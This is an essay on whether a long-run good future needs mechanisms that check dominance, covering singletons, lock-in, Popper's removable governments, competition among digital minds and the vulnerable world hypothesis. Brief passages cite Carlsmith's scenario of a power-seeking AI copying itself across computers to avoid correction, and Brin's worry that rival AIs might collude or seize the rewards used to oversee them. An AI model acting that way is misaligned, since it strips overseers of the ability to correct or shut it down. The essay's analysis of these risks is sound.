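# Does Humanity's Long-Run Future Depend on a Mechanism That Stops One Species Dominating the Rest?

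## What it means for dominance to correct itself

Researchers who study humanity's prospects over thousands or millions of years worry that one person, state or species could become too strong for all the others together to resist. It is unclear what would then correct a serious mistake by the strongest party. *What is a Singleton?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), lists what can happen to a failing state now, while many states share the world. A state that stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system may fall behind its competitors. Other states may invade it or intervene in its affairs, and some of its people may emigrate. Foreign science and technology may filter in, and the example of more successful societies may inspire reform or revolution. Bostrom pointed out that none of these processes would operate under a single bad power with no rivals.

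History has examples of most of them. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) collects several as part of its argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do practically all human work at least as well and as cheaply as people, could make institutions last for millions of years. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years, when Germany lost the Second World War. The Aztec empire had lasted about a century when Spanish conquistadors and their native allies invaded. Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was fairly isolated, but its government rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The paper also cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in non-totalitarian societies were so obviously richer and happier.

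Outside pressure forced a change in all these cases, but what it changed didn't always need correcting. The conquest of Mexico replaced one dominant power with another. Japan's government dropped a policy because foreigners had better weapons, which doesn't show that the policy was bad. The processes on Bostrom's list are real but crude. Invasion and competition harm weak states, and they harm badly governed states only to the extent that bad government makes them weak. Emigration and the example of other countries depend more directly on how well people live, but a government can limit their effect by closing its borders and censoring the news.

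### Dominance, singletons and lock-in

Dominance is the ability of one agent, group or species to get its way in a domain even if all the others resist together. The domain may be narrow, so a firm can dominate a market without having an army. Under this strict definition, the strongest state in the world is not dominant if an alliance of the other states could stop it.

Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a tyranny, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that spreads everywhere because people find it in their interest to follow and enforce it. A world government would not qualify if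 independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth. A singleton could also contain people with many different aims, as a liberal democracy does. Bostrom thinks singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and that a good one could solve coordination problems that separate powers may be unable to solve.

A self-correcting mechanism is a process that tends to reduce dominance, or to reverse its harmful results, without depending on the dominant party's goodwill. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies within itself to spread its risks. This would be sensible, but it would not qualify as a self-correcting mechanism, because the singleton could end it whenever it liked. The singletons most in need of such a policy are also the least likely to adopt it. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill,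 raises the similar possibility that a world dictator might later cede power or reflect at length on his values. This could rescue the future, but nobody could count on it, and it would not be a mechanism because it would depend on the dictator's goodwill.

Lock-in is harder to define. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) describes the loss of humanity's potential as getting locked into a bad set of futures: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman quote his definition of lock-in, that key aspects of civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change", but prefer one based on uncertainty. On their definition, a feature of the future becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then, and afterwards a much smaller set of possibilities has any non-trivial probability. These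 probabilities are those of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations run their course, but who still treats the weather and other effectively unpredictable processes as random.

The choice between these definitions matters when rulers could change course but won't. Suppose a world ruler could free his subjects tomorrow but almost certainly never will. If he counts as someone able to make changes, Ord's definition leaves this future open. Under the other definition, the future closed once his rule was secure and his intentions were settled. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reject Ord's wording because it requires deciding whose options count, which is difficult when some of the beings involved have been built to dislike certain changes. Forethought's essay adds that rulers who could change their minds but won't are among the central cases the concept should capture.

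The definition based on uncertainty seems clearly better for the question of self-correction. A mechanism has to work without the ruler's goodwill, so the ruler's freedom to relent should not count as an exit. An acknowledged weakness of the definition is that it does not distinguish a rash decision to lock in one person's current best guess about society from the settled view of a thoughtful society that has done most of its thinking but remains open to argument. It also lacks a sharp boundary, since nothing determines how much uncertainty is "notable".

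On this definition, lock-in can be bad, as with human extinction, or good, as with a lasting guarantee of basic rights. It can also happen with nobody in charge, for example if many independent groups sent colonists into space in different directions and global coordination became permanently infeasible. Dominance can be temporary, so *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) treats concentration of power and the lock-in of values as separate dangers, though some of the same technologies could bring about both. A global government, one of the examples on Bostrom's list, shows how the first could lead to the second. It would have no competing states to force changes on it, so its constitution could last an extremely long time.

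### Preventing, removing and correcting

A check on power might prevent dominance from arising, remove a party that already dominates, or correct that party's errors while it stays in power. People who agree that power needs checking often differ on which of these they mean.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses the word "correction" for noticing that an AI system is seeking power in unintended ways and stopping it from gaining or keeping that power. His easy example is a laboratory that sees its system try to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts the system down. In his hard example, the system has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world. Delay helps the system in such cases, which is a reason to value prevention above a plan for removal.

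A dominant party might also be corrected while it stays in power. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe a "dominant institution" with uncontested military and economic strength and an unlimited supply of loyal AI agents. They argue that no revolt could overthrow it, but note that its population might still be able to change the system by voting. They think it is plausibly good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Voting would count as a self-correcting mechanism only if the incumbent could not cancel it, since otherwise each election would be a concession by the incumbent. The founders could meet this condition by building the army and police to obey the winner of each election. That would require goodwill from the founders but not from later incumbents.

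The three jobs can also conflict. Japan's government after 1853 corrected what it had come to see as a weakness, and a government that corrects its weaknesses becomes harder to remove. A dominant power that listened carefully to its critics might last much longer. People who object only to its mistakes would welcome that, but people who object to dominance itself would not.

### Individuals, states and species

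Checks also differ depending on who dominates. An individual dictator never has to hear an opposing view. Forethought's essay argues that moral progress often depends on open debate, which puts people under social pressure to justify their views, and that a dictator would escape this pressure. A dominant country or a world government could preserve this source of correction by keeping free debate at home, but it would still lose the pressure from rival states.

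A species can dominate without acting as one agent. Carlsmith observes that no single human or human institution rules the world, yet chimpanzees are disempowered relative to humans. Every process on Bostrom's list operates among human states. States compete, invade one another and copy one another's inventions, and in some of them voters remove governments. None of this has given chimpanzees a say. When one empire displaces another, a forest passes from one set of human owners to the next. A mechanism that stops any person or state from dominating may therefore do nothing to stop a species from dominating. Carlsmith likewise concludes that many competing AI systems could leave humans without power even if no one system dominated the others.

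He calls the broader argument from chimpanzees, that people should be wary of building anything more intelligent than themselves, "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. Human control over other species has limits, and it may owe as much to accumulated culture and technology as to individual intelligence; a lone, uneducated human would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Humans will also control many aspects of how they build AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. These are good objections to treating the comparison as a forecast, but they don't affect the narrower point that a species can dominate without a ruler, as humans do now.

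If a species can dominate, we also need to say whose future is at stake. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, because he sees no reason to suppose that the boundaries of the biological species *Homo sapiens* match what people have reason to value. He thinks that descendants too changed to count as the same species might be a great improvement, and that permanently ruling out such a change could itself be a catastrophe. On this view, the end of human dominance would not automatically be a loss. His definition does not settle how much weight the interests of chimpanzees should carry.

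### Two questions and four positions

Whether a good future requires a self-correcting mechanism is logically independent of whether one exists or could be made.

Whether a good future requires a mechanism depends partly on what counts as failure. Bostrom writes of civilisation reaching technological maturity, close to the greatest productivity and control over nature that it could feasibly attain, in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". A dismal future realises only a small part of the value that was possible, and an irremediable flaw is one that nobody can feasibly fix later. By this standard, a dominant party that got everything right at the first attempt would need no correcting. The claim that a good future requires a mechanism therefore means that success without one is too unlikely to rely on, which is a stronger claim than saying a mechanism would help.

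Whether such a mechanism can exist is mostly an empirical question, and the longer it has to work, the harder the standard is to meet. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a permanently stable state, it should expect to end up in one eventually. If, for illustration, the chance were 1 per cent per century, the society would have about a 37 per cent chance of avoiding such a state for 10,000 years and about a 0.004 per cent chance of avoiding it for 100,000. A check that usually works will eventually fail unless its chance of failure keeps falling. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that some degree of stability may be necessary to keep bad values from ever becoming locked in. Someone who wants everything to stay correctable therefore seems to need one exception, a correcting process that is itself close to permanent.

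There are four positions in the debate. The first is that every power must stay correctable, because present ideas about what is valuable may be badly mistaken. The second is that only a single authority can steer the future, because competition among separate powers would lead to an outcome none of them would have chosen. The third is that evolution prevents lasting dominance, because variation and selection keep producing new challengers. The fourth is that the dominant party's values matter more than checks on it, because a well-checked power with poor aims could still waste most of the future's potential.

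Some of these positions are compatible. Someone could believe that only a single authority can steer the future and still want that authority to answer to voters, as Bostrom's democratic world republic might. Someone convinced that evolution brings down every winner could still think it works too slowly or tends to replace winners with something worse.

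## The case that every power must remain correctable

The case for keeping every power correctable starts from how often people are wrong. Any ruler, or a whole species, can be mistaken about what works or what is right, and some mistakes come to light only generations later. Roman law treated slaves as property, and a Roman government able to make its moral code permanent would have kept slavery. A ruler whom others can challenge has to respond to a known mistake or risk losing office, while a ruler beyond challenge might respond but doesn't have to. He may get through a few decades on luck and good sense, but over thousands of generations he and his successors will make many more mistakes, and the ones they choose not to correct will accumulate.

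This argument applies equally whether or not powerful people are wicked. Even a well-meaning world government would need to remain correctable, because it could hold false beliefs without knowing it. The argument's best-known defenders disagree, though, about what a check on power should do.

### Removing bad rulers without violence

The philosopher Karl Popper (1988), in *The open society and its enemies revisited*, complained that political thinkers from Plato to Marx had all asked "Who should rule?" Plato's answer was the best people, and Marx's was the workers. Popper wanted to replace this with the more practical question of how to set up a state so that its people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. The best answer he knew of was a constitution under which a majority vote can dismiss the government.

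The majority doesn't have to be wise for this to work. Popper denied that majority votes are always, or even usually, right. He pointed to the Athenian practice of ostracism, in which citizens banished someone as a precaution, without trying him or regarding him as guilty. A vote to dismiss a government can work similarly, since voters can agree that the people in charge should go without agreeing on what went wrong or what should happen next.

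Stabroek News' *How can we minimise misrule?* (2016) explains why Popper thought the old question did harm. Anyone who asks where sovereignty should lie assumes that sole and ultimate power must lie somewhere. Most societies have several centres of power that partly conflict, and none should get its own way in everything. Similarly, anyone who asks which agency should be a singleton, with the last word over the whole world, has already accepted that one should exist.

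Popper opposed proportional representation, although it spreads power among more parties, because it tends to produce coalitions, which reduce each partner's responsibility for what the government does. A party that loses 5 or 10 per cent of its votes may stay in office and treat the loss as a passing dip in popularity. In a two-party system, he argued, the losing party takes its defeat seriously and looks for new ideas. This argument rests largely on his impression of how British and American parties behave, so it is weaker than his general theory. But he was right that voters can't dismiss the people responsible for a mistake if they can't tell who those people are.

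He also wrote that even a benevolent dictator would rob everyone else of their responsibility. If he was right, an unchecked power would spoil the future even if it never made a policy error. The rest of the case is about errors, so it would have little force against an infallible ruler.

### Institutions that look for their own mistakes

Dismissing a government every few years does little about mistakes that voters and politicians share. The physicist David Deutsch (2013), in *Why It's Good To Be Wrong*, discusses fallibilism, the view that people can be mistaken in anything they think or do. In a passage quoted in IdeaFestival's *Perfection?*, he applies this view to politics, writing that every tyranny has claimed to know how to organise society to minimise errors, from the divine right of kings to centralised economic planning. He would instead set up traditions of criticism that let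 people detect and eliminate errors.

The quotation site Quotewise has Deutsch asking whether the imperative "not to destroy the means of correcting mistakes" might be the only moral imperative, with all other moral truths following from it. The podcast episode *Do Not Destroy The Means of Error Correction* traces the line to his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, in which Socrates talks with the god Hermes. The imperative is appealing as a rule for people with power over the long-run future, because a society that keeps its means of correction has some chance of recovering from its other mistakes. It is much less convincing as the whole of morality, because someone who tortures an animal in private does something terribly wrong without damaging science, elections or free speech.

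The historian Yuval Noah Harari compares institutions by how well they correct themselves. Wink's (2025) reading notes on Harari's book *Nexus* give the example of early scientific bodies such as the Royal Society of London, founded in 1660. These bodies gained influence slowly by questioning themselves and correcting their errors, which the church had no mechanism for doing. Religions came to accept that individual believers make mistakes, but not that the religion's own interpretation could be wrong. A secular institution can likewise be strict about personal misconduct and still have no way of discovering that one of its rules is bad.

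Philosophy Now's review *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* describes this contrast in politics, where democracies largely correct themselves and totalitarian systems largely don't. Under totalitarianism, all information flows to the centre, which receives more than it can handle. It then makes serious mistakes and has no mechanism for correcting them.

Harari also argues that human power always comes from cooperation among large numbers of people, most of whom have never met but who believe the same stories about a nation, a god or a currency. He therefore rejects the idea that the trouble lies in the character of individual leaders. If he is right, choosing humbler leaders won't be enough. The shared beliefs must be open to correction too, and members of a large organisation have most reason to protect those beliefs.

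### Rivals that expose each other's faults

The science-fiction writer David Brin relies on competition more than on any institution's willingness to examine itself. In *Science as the ultimate accountability process*, Brin (2025) observes that everyone is deluded about something, but people seldom share the same delusions, so they can often see each other's errors when they can't see their own. He blames 6,000 years of dreadful government on the fact that rulers in most societies silenced the critics who might have helped them. His remedy is "reciprocal accountability", in which rivals watch each other and point out apparent mistakes.

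Brin's WIRED essay *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (2023) lists markets, science, democracy, courts and sport as arenas where rivals have held each other accountable, though never perfectly. He proposes the same for AI, arguing that people will soon be too slow to catch an advanced AI system cheating, but that a rival system might. Each system would have a registered identity, traceable to a particular piece of hardware, so that others could hold it responsible for its actions. It would earn rewards, such as extra memory or processing power, for exposing bad behaviour by other systems. People and companies could refuse to do business with any system that failed to identify itself. Brin adds that there can be no such rivalry if a single corporation or politburo controls the leading systems. He admits that he doesn't know whether the scheme would work.

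Reciprocal accountability, as the WIRED essay describes it, also requires rivals of "relatively equal competitive strength". A dominant power has no equals, so the method might help to stop any party from becoming dominant but could do little to correct one that already was. The pressures that Bostrom described among competing states have the same limit. Rivals may also collude. Two companies that both profit from hiding a defect will keep quiet unless they would gain more by exposing it.

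### A worked example

The value of correction depends on how often serious errors happen, how quickly people repair them, and how long the means of repair lasts. To use invented numbers, suppose a civilisation is always either sound or in serious error, and a sound one has a 1 per cent chance of falling into error in each generation. If it can never recover, it has about a 37 per cent chance (0.99^100) of still being sound after 100 generations, as in the earlier illustration of lock-in.

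If the civilisation also has a way of repairing errors, with a 20 per cent chance of success in each generation, an error will last five generations on average. The civilisation still has a 1 per cent chance of falling into error in each generation that it is sound. In the long run, falls into error must balance recoveries, so if *p* is the share of time it spends in error, then 0.01 × (1 − *p*) = 0.20 × *p*. This gives *p* = 0.01/0.21, or about 5 per cent. Even a repair process that fails four times out of five therefore keeps the civilisation sound about 95 per cent of the time.

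*The Fallibility of Nexus Chapter 4*, a blog post that agrees with Harari about the value of self-correction, argues that he overestimates its speed and effectiveness. Slower repair would leave the civilisation in error for much more of its time, a third of it if the chance of repair were 2 per cent per generation instead of 20.

A civilisation can also lose its means of repair, for example when a government abolishes elections. Suppose each generation has a 0.1 per cent chance of losing it permanently. The means of repair then has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 generations (0.999^1,000) and less than a 0.01 per cent chance of lasting 10,000. Once it is gone, the civilisation will sooner or later make an error that it can't repair. But if the chance of losing it halved every 100 generations, the means of repair would have about an 82 per cent chance of lasting forever.

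Popper saw that the check needs protection. Most constitutions require a majority of perhaps two-thirds or three-quarters for fundamental changes, but he pointed out that such a rule still allows a vote to end democracy. He held that no majority, however large, should be entitled to abandon the rule of law that lets people dismiss their government. Writing this into a constitution would not stop a party that controlled the army. Protecting a check can also protect its faults. Popper noted that citizens were a minority of the people living in Athens, and an unamendable Athenian constitution would have preserved the exclusion of everyone else along with the assembly. The power to dismiss rulers may need near-permanent protection, but later generations should be free to extend it to more people.

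The example treats all errors as repairable, but extinction is not. If one error in ten were beyond repair, the civilisation would have less than a 40 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 generations without an irreparable error, even if it repaired all the others immediately. The example also assumes that the chance of repair stays constant, but some errors, such as handing power to a dictator, damage the means of repair. Some errors therefore have to be prevented, because nobody could correct them afterwards.

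### Who decides what counts as a mistake

The example rests on the assumption that people can tell a sound civilisation from one in error. *The Fallibility of Nexus Chapter 4* makes a related criticism of Harari, that he presumes there is an underlying truth people can access. Scientists can often agree that an experiment has contradicted a prediction, but in morality and politics people disagree about what failure would look like, and a majority may "correct" a policy of religious tolerance that was already right. If such false corrections raised the chance of falling into error from 1 to 2 per cent per generation, the civilisation in the example would spend about 9 per cent of its time in error instead of 5.

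One reply is that uncertainty about morality doesn't make all moral views equally good. A contribution to Edge, a website of essays on science and ideas, treats moral rules as provisional attempts to solve problems of cooperation and conflict. People can improve these rules, and have, without first agreeing on a complete moral theory. Popper's approach offers another reply, since voters can dismiss a government without sharing any standard.

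Popper's approach works better for removing rulers than for improving values over the long run. An electorate could replace one bad government with another indefinitely. We can expect correction to produce a good future only if we also believe that open criticism tends to lead people towards better views. The abolition of slavery is encouraging evidence, but we are judging it by the standards we ended up with, and almost any society would see improvement if it judged the past by its own standards. Keeping power correctable therefore offers less assurance than the 5 per cent figure suggests. This doesn't help the case for unchecked power, because an unchecked ruler would need a reliable moral standard even more than an electorate does.

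### People and animals who cannot use the checks

A check on power may not help people who can't use it. Times Higher Education's review of Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity* reports that he contrasts open societies such as Athens, where criticism flourished, with closed ones such as Sparta. Yet most people in Athens could not vote in its assembly. Today at least four and a half million people are stateless, according to a contribution to GLOBALCIT's online citizenship forum *Political Animals*. They lack what the philosopher Hannah Arendt called the "right to have rights", which depends on belonging to a political community.

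People who don't yet exist are in an even weaker position. In *Notes on dynamism, power, & virtue*, Lizka (2025) worries that people now alive could lock future beings in by claiming too much power over them. Lizka quotes Carlsmith's point that a democratic procedure would help little, because even if everyone alive took part in settling the values of the future, they would be a tiny number compared with all the beings their choice would affect.

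For other animals the exclusion is almost complete. In *Where politics fails*, Sue Donaldson argues that governments lack "receptors", meaning parts that can receive demands on behalf of animals and act on them. No ministry has both the power and the duty to protect animals. Animals benefit mostly as a by-product of human interests, as when cities create off-lead parks for dog owners. Some constitutional documents mention the sentience or dignity of animals, but their drafters took care to leave existing uses of animals alone. Donaldson is an advocate for animals and puts the point strongly, but the general pattern is hard to dispute. A court may punish a man for beating his dog while the law permits farming animals for food. This resembles Harari's account of religion, in which the institution admits that individuals do wrong but never questions its own doctrine.

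In the worked example, the chance of repair could depend heavily on who is harmed. Suppose that errors harming voters have a 20 per cent chance of repair in each generation, while errors harming animals have a 0.1 per cent chance. If each kind of error has a 1 per cent chance of arising in each generation, voters would be harmed about 5 per cent of the time and animals about 91 per cent of the time. A civilisation could therefore have institutions that serve its human members very well and still be a lasting disaster for everyone else.

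More criticism wouldn't necessarily help, because people have to regard something as a possible error before they will criticise it. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, a commentary on Deutsch's work, lists concern for animal welfare among the beliefs that his ideas can lead people to abandon. If that is a fair reading, a community could be devoted to correcting errors and still not see animal suffering as an error.

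Humans could end up in a similar position. Brin compares people overseeing AI to grandfathers who control all the money but have to take a teenager's word about new technology. His system of rewards could work as long as people controlled the memory and processing power used as rewards. If AI systems took control of these, people would have nothing to offer in return for exposing a fault, and rival systems might have no reason to expose faults that harmed only humans.

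Defenders of correction can reply that excluded groups have often won rights from the people who excluded them, as women won the vote from parliaments of men. But women could argue, organise and refuse to cooperate, and their opponents could understand what they were asking for. A hen has none of these advantages, so someone else has to seek any correction on her behalf.

### Political representation for animals

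Donaldson and the philosopher Will Kymlicka think animals need a place in politics, not just kinder treatment by human rulers. Their *Political Animals* proposes different arrangements according to how closely animals live with people. Domesticated animals would be fellow citizens, because humans bred them into dependence and built societies on their labour. The model is a sanctuary for formerly farmed animals, where people watch how the animals use the space and respond by, for example, building a larger pond or more shelters. Wild animals that live among people, such as raccoons and rats, would share territory with humans without belonging to the same society, as separate communities share a forest or a pasture. Animals living far from people would govern themselves. Humans would give up their claims to much of the land and water where these animals live, and deal with them through a kind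 of diplomacy.

Donaldson's essay applies this last idea to J-pod, a group of orca families living off the west coast of North America. The orcas would have a veto over boat traffic, fishing and pollution in their waters. Orcas can't cast a veto in any ordinary sense, so people would have to infer one from their behaviour, and those people might have interests of their own. Donaldson recognises this danger, and in an interview with Eva Meijer in *Doing Politics with Animals*, she criticises arrangements in which self-appointed humans act "on behalf of" animals and treat them as wards.

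Her alternative depends on animals being able to take part in politics. Critics of the pair's earlier book *Zoopolis* said that this requires a conscious intention to change political relationships, which animals probably lack. Donaldson thinks this requirement is too narrow, and cites a troop of olive baboons in which tuberculosis killed the dominant males. The survivors adopted more tolerant ways of living together and passed them on to young males arriving from other troops. The new culture outlasted all the original survivors. This is good evidence that baboons can maintain a social order that suits them better, but not that they can hold anyone to account, since a disease removed the dominant males. It also tells us little about how baboons could influence a human government. Rainer Bauböck, in *Can Human and Non-human Animals be Political Equals?*, accepts that animals are political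 beings and says we then need to clarify how human politics should relate to theirs.

Guardianship may be more practical than Donaldson allows. Young children, like orcas, can't vote or bring lawsuits, so adults act for them, and courts can replace a guardian who does it badly. An independent office with the power to sue and to delay harmful projects would probably do more for J-pod than trying to find out what the orcas want. Brin's method could help keep such an office honest if several organisations had the right to speak for the same animals and each had a reason to expose the others' mistakes.

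Representation of this kind would depend on human goodwill, so it would not strictly be a self-correcting mechanism against human dominance. Courts could enforce it against a government or fishing company, but if people in general decided to abolish it, the animals could not stop them. Its supporters could make abolition harder by giving it the same constitutional protection as elections, but they would first have to persuade enough humans to agree.

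## The case that only a single authority can steer the future

Voters, courts and rivals can correct a decision only if somebody made one. Some of the largest changes in history happened without anyone deciding on them, because people who adopted a new way of life defeated or outnumbered those who didn't. If no agent can overrule all the others, competition may determine which ways of life survive, whatever most people want. Writers who fear this see the absence of dominance as the danger, and for them the most obvious remedy is a singleton, Bostrom's term for a single decision-making agency at the highest level.

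### Changes that nobody chose

The researcher Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition drives in a direction almost no one would have chosen. His main example from the past is the rise of farming. Farmers got more food from a given area of land than hunter-gatherers did, so they could support larger populations and tended to win fights over land. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. After thousands of years, nearly everyone lived by farming, although early farmers had worse diets and more disease than hunter-gatherers. The writer Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, since no one chose it.

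Good institutions would not have helped the foragers much. A band could have understood that farming would harm its health and voted to keep foraging, and it would still have lost its land to neighboring farmers.

Competition doesn't always make a future evolutionary in this sense. A society that sets up markets or elections on purpose has chosen to have competition, and a compromise that leaves everyone a little dissatisfied is also a choice. An evolutionary future can also be good under this definition. Farming eventually made modern medicine possible, and few people today would go back. But Assadi points out that being competitive and being morally desirable are different properties, so it would be strange if they always went together. If the best possible futures are far better than merely good ones, even a fairly close match between the two properties could lose most of the available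 value. The political scientist Allan Dafoe calls this kind of loss "value erosion".

Competition seems to constrain people much less now than it did when they were foragers. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably make them poorer. Some constitutions and religious practices have lasted for centuries without giving their followers any obvious advantage. Assadi gives two reasons why this freedom may be temporary. Most people now live well above subsistence, but if the available resources can produce only so much wealth, population growth could eventually push incomes back down. Technology also changes so fast now that a practice that succeeds under one set of conditions has little time to spread before the conditions change. If invention slowed down, more competitive practices would have time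 to displace the others.

The fall in birth rates in rich countries counts against the worry about population only if it extends to every group, because a group that kept having large families would gradually replace the rest.

### Selection among digital minds

Birth rates would matter much less if most minds ran on computers, since anyone with enough hardware could copy a successful mind. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) disputes the belief that evolution tends towards more valuable forms of life. It describes two futures in which evolution still produces complex and intelligent systems but removes what people care about.

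In one of these futures, digital minds replace more and more of their faculties with specialised standard modules that do each job better. Eventually the most efficient arrangement contains nothing resembling a whole person, and possibly nothing conscious. An advanced economy would still exist, but nobody would benefit from it. In the other future, minds may remain conscious but no longer do anything for its own sake. Humans enjoy music, jokes and play partly because these activities helped their ancestors to attract mates and allies. A digital worker might prove its abilities with less effort by letting an employer inspect it, and any time it then spent on music would only reduce its output.

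Assadi compares such losses to whales losing their feet. He suggests that competition could also give digital minds more joy in their work, or more fear of doing it badly. The difference would be enormous for the minds, but employers would have no commercial reason to prefer joy if fear worked equally well. Whether selection could remove consciousness depends on whether a mind can do the same work without it, which nobody knows.

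A small advantage in copying would be enough for one kind of digital mind to dominate. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 per cent of digital minds give up all leisure and so leave 5 per cent more copies than the others in each round of copying. Even if none of the others changed its opinion of leisure, the minds without leisure would make up half the population after about 94 rounds and 99 per cent after about 188. At one round a day, that would take about six months.

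Bostrom suggests reshaping the "fitness function", which means changing what helps a mind to leave more copies. In the example, a tax on minds that gave up leisure could cancel their 5 per cent advantage. A single country could introduce this tax, but its economy would then grow more slowly than those of countries without it, and the same selection would take place among countries. The tax would need to apply wherever, and for as long as, minds could copy themselves. He therefore thinks that reshaping the fitness function requires a singleton. He makes a similar argument about a race to colonise space, which the economist Robin Hanson has modelled.

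The same problem already affects how people treat other animals. A country that bans a cheap but cruel way of keeping hens may import eggs from countries that allow it. A world authority could ban the practice everywhere, but it could also require every country to allow it, and the hens would have no say in the decision.

### Inventions that could devastate civilisation

Selection works gradually, but a single invention might do its damage quickly. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people can't put a drawn ball back.

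His hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade.

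His best-known example supposes that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A small fraction of people would use one, out of hatred, for extortion or to see what happened, and they might destroy hundreds of cities. Other black balls would lead to disaster through ordinary motives. If nuclear submarines were easy to track, whichever superpower struck first might survive almost unharmed, so each would be afraid to wait. If the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, billions of people could cause a catastrophe by driving and heating their homes.

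Competition can push cautious people into taking terrible risks. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that it wouldn't. Bostrom asks what the leaders of the Manhattan Project would have done if the calculations had left a 1 per cent chance of ignition, and settling the question would have taken ten more years. They would have wanted humanity to wait, but they might have gone ahead anyway because Hitler might not have waited. A single authority with no rivals could have waited the ten years.

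Some of these examples support a world government more than others. Global coordination would deal with the first strike and the warmer climate, but the home-made bomb requires extremely thorough policing inside every country, which a world government might or might not provide. Bostrom also describes purely accidental disasters, such as a physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet. He defines these as cases where the people involved would have gone ahead even if they had been well coordinated, so a singleton would not protect against them.

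He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident it is false. No civilisation seems to have destroyed itself with its own inventions so far. He attributes this to luck, but someone else could reasonably take it as weak evidence that black balls are rare.

### Three ways to escape competition

Assadi thinks a world government is only one of three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. It could do so by banning practices that give their users an advantage but have results nobody wants. This would make it possible to choose the future, though the choice could still be a bad one.

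Strong multilateral coordination could do the same without a central power. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, prevented overfishing by limiting the number of licences and dividing the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting places and moved along one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. They enforced the rules themselves. States have managed something similar by agreeing to limit CFCs, which damage the ozone layer.

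Agreements about power are harder to keep, because they can change who is able to break them. In Assadi's example, two countries agree that one of them would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by giving that country 60 per cent of the disputed resources. But those resources would make it stronger, and nothing would stop it from demanding more. One proposed solution is for each side to deposit a large sum that it loses if it breaks the agreement. This might work for agreements about pollution, but it seems much less likely to restrain a country that expects to gain control of the whole world.

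The remaining condition is a strong defensive advantage, which would let a group ignore its competitors without being conquered. Before farmers had ships that could reach the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, the islanders could keep hunting and gathering without persuading anyone or winning a war, no matter how many people farming supported elsewhere.

If a world with none of these conditions must have an evolutionary future, then the chance of such a future can't be lower than the chance that all three are absent. Assadi writes this as a product:

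P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

He doesn't defend particular numbers, but invented ones show how the reasoning works. Suppose the three chances are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7. Their product is 0.252, so the chance of an evolutionary future is at least about 25 per cent. To bring that figure below 1 per cent, someone equally confident about each condition would have to give each about a 78 per cent chance of being present even if the earlier ones were absent. If they kept the first two figures at 0.6, they would have to be about 97 per cent sure of a strong defensive advantage. Few people have good grounds for that much confidence about the distant future.

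The 25 per cent figure needs some adjustment. Assadi notes that humanity might go extinct, or lose power to uncontrolled AI, before an evolutionary future could come about. A one-in-five chance of that would lower the figure to about 20 per cent. Nor is an evolutionary future inevitable without the three conditions, because unguided competition might happen to lead somewhere that many people would have chosen. A one-in-five chance of this would lower the figure further, to about 16 per cent. But the figure could also be too low, because the conditions have to last. A world government that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a small part of the time that Earth will remain habitable, so the chance that a lasting one is absent could be well above 0.6. The calculation can't establish how likely an evolutionary future is, but it makes the possibility hard to dismiss.

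It also seems to show that a single authority isn't the only way to steer the future. How far this counts against Bostrom depends on what he means by a singleton. His definition is broad enough to include a universal moral code, and a treaty that permanently bound every power would be much the same. Assadi accepts that the line between world government and strong coordination is blurred, citing the United States before its present constitution, which could count as one state or many. Under the broad definition, the only real alternative to a singleton is a strong defensive advantage. People who fear world government may not object to a singleton that consists of a very good treaty.

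### Whether the world is moving towards one government

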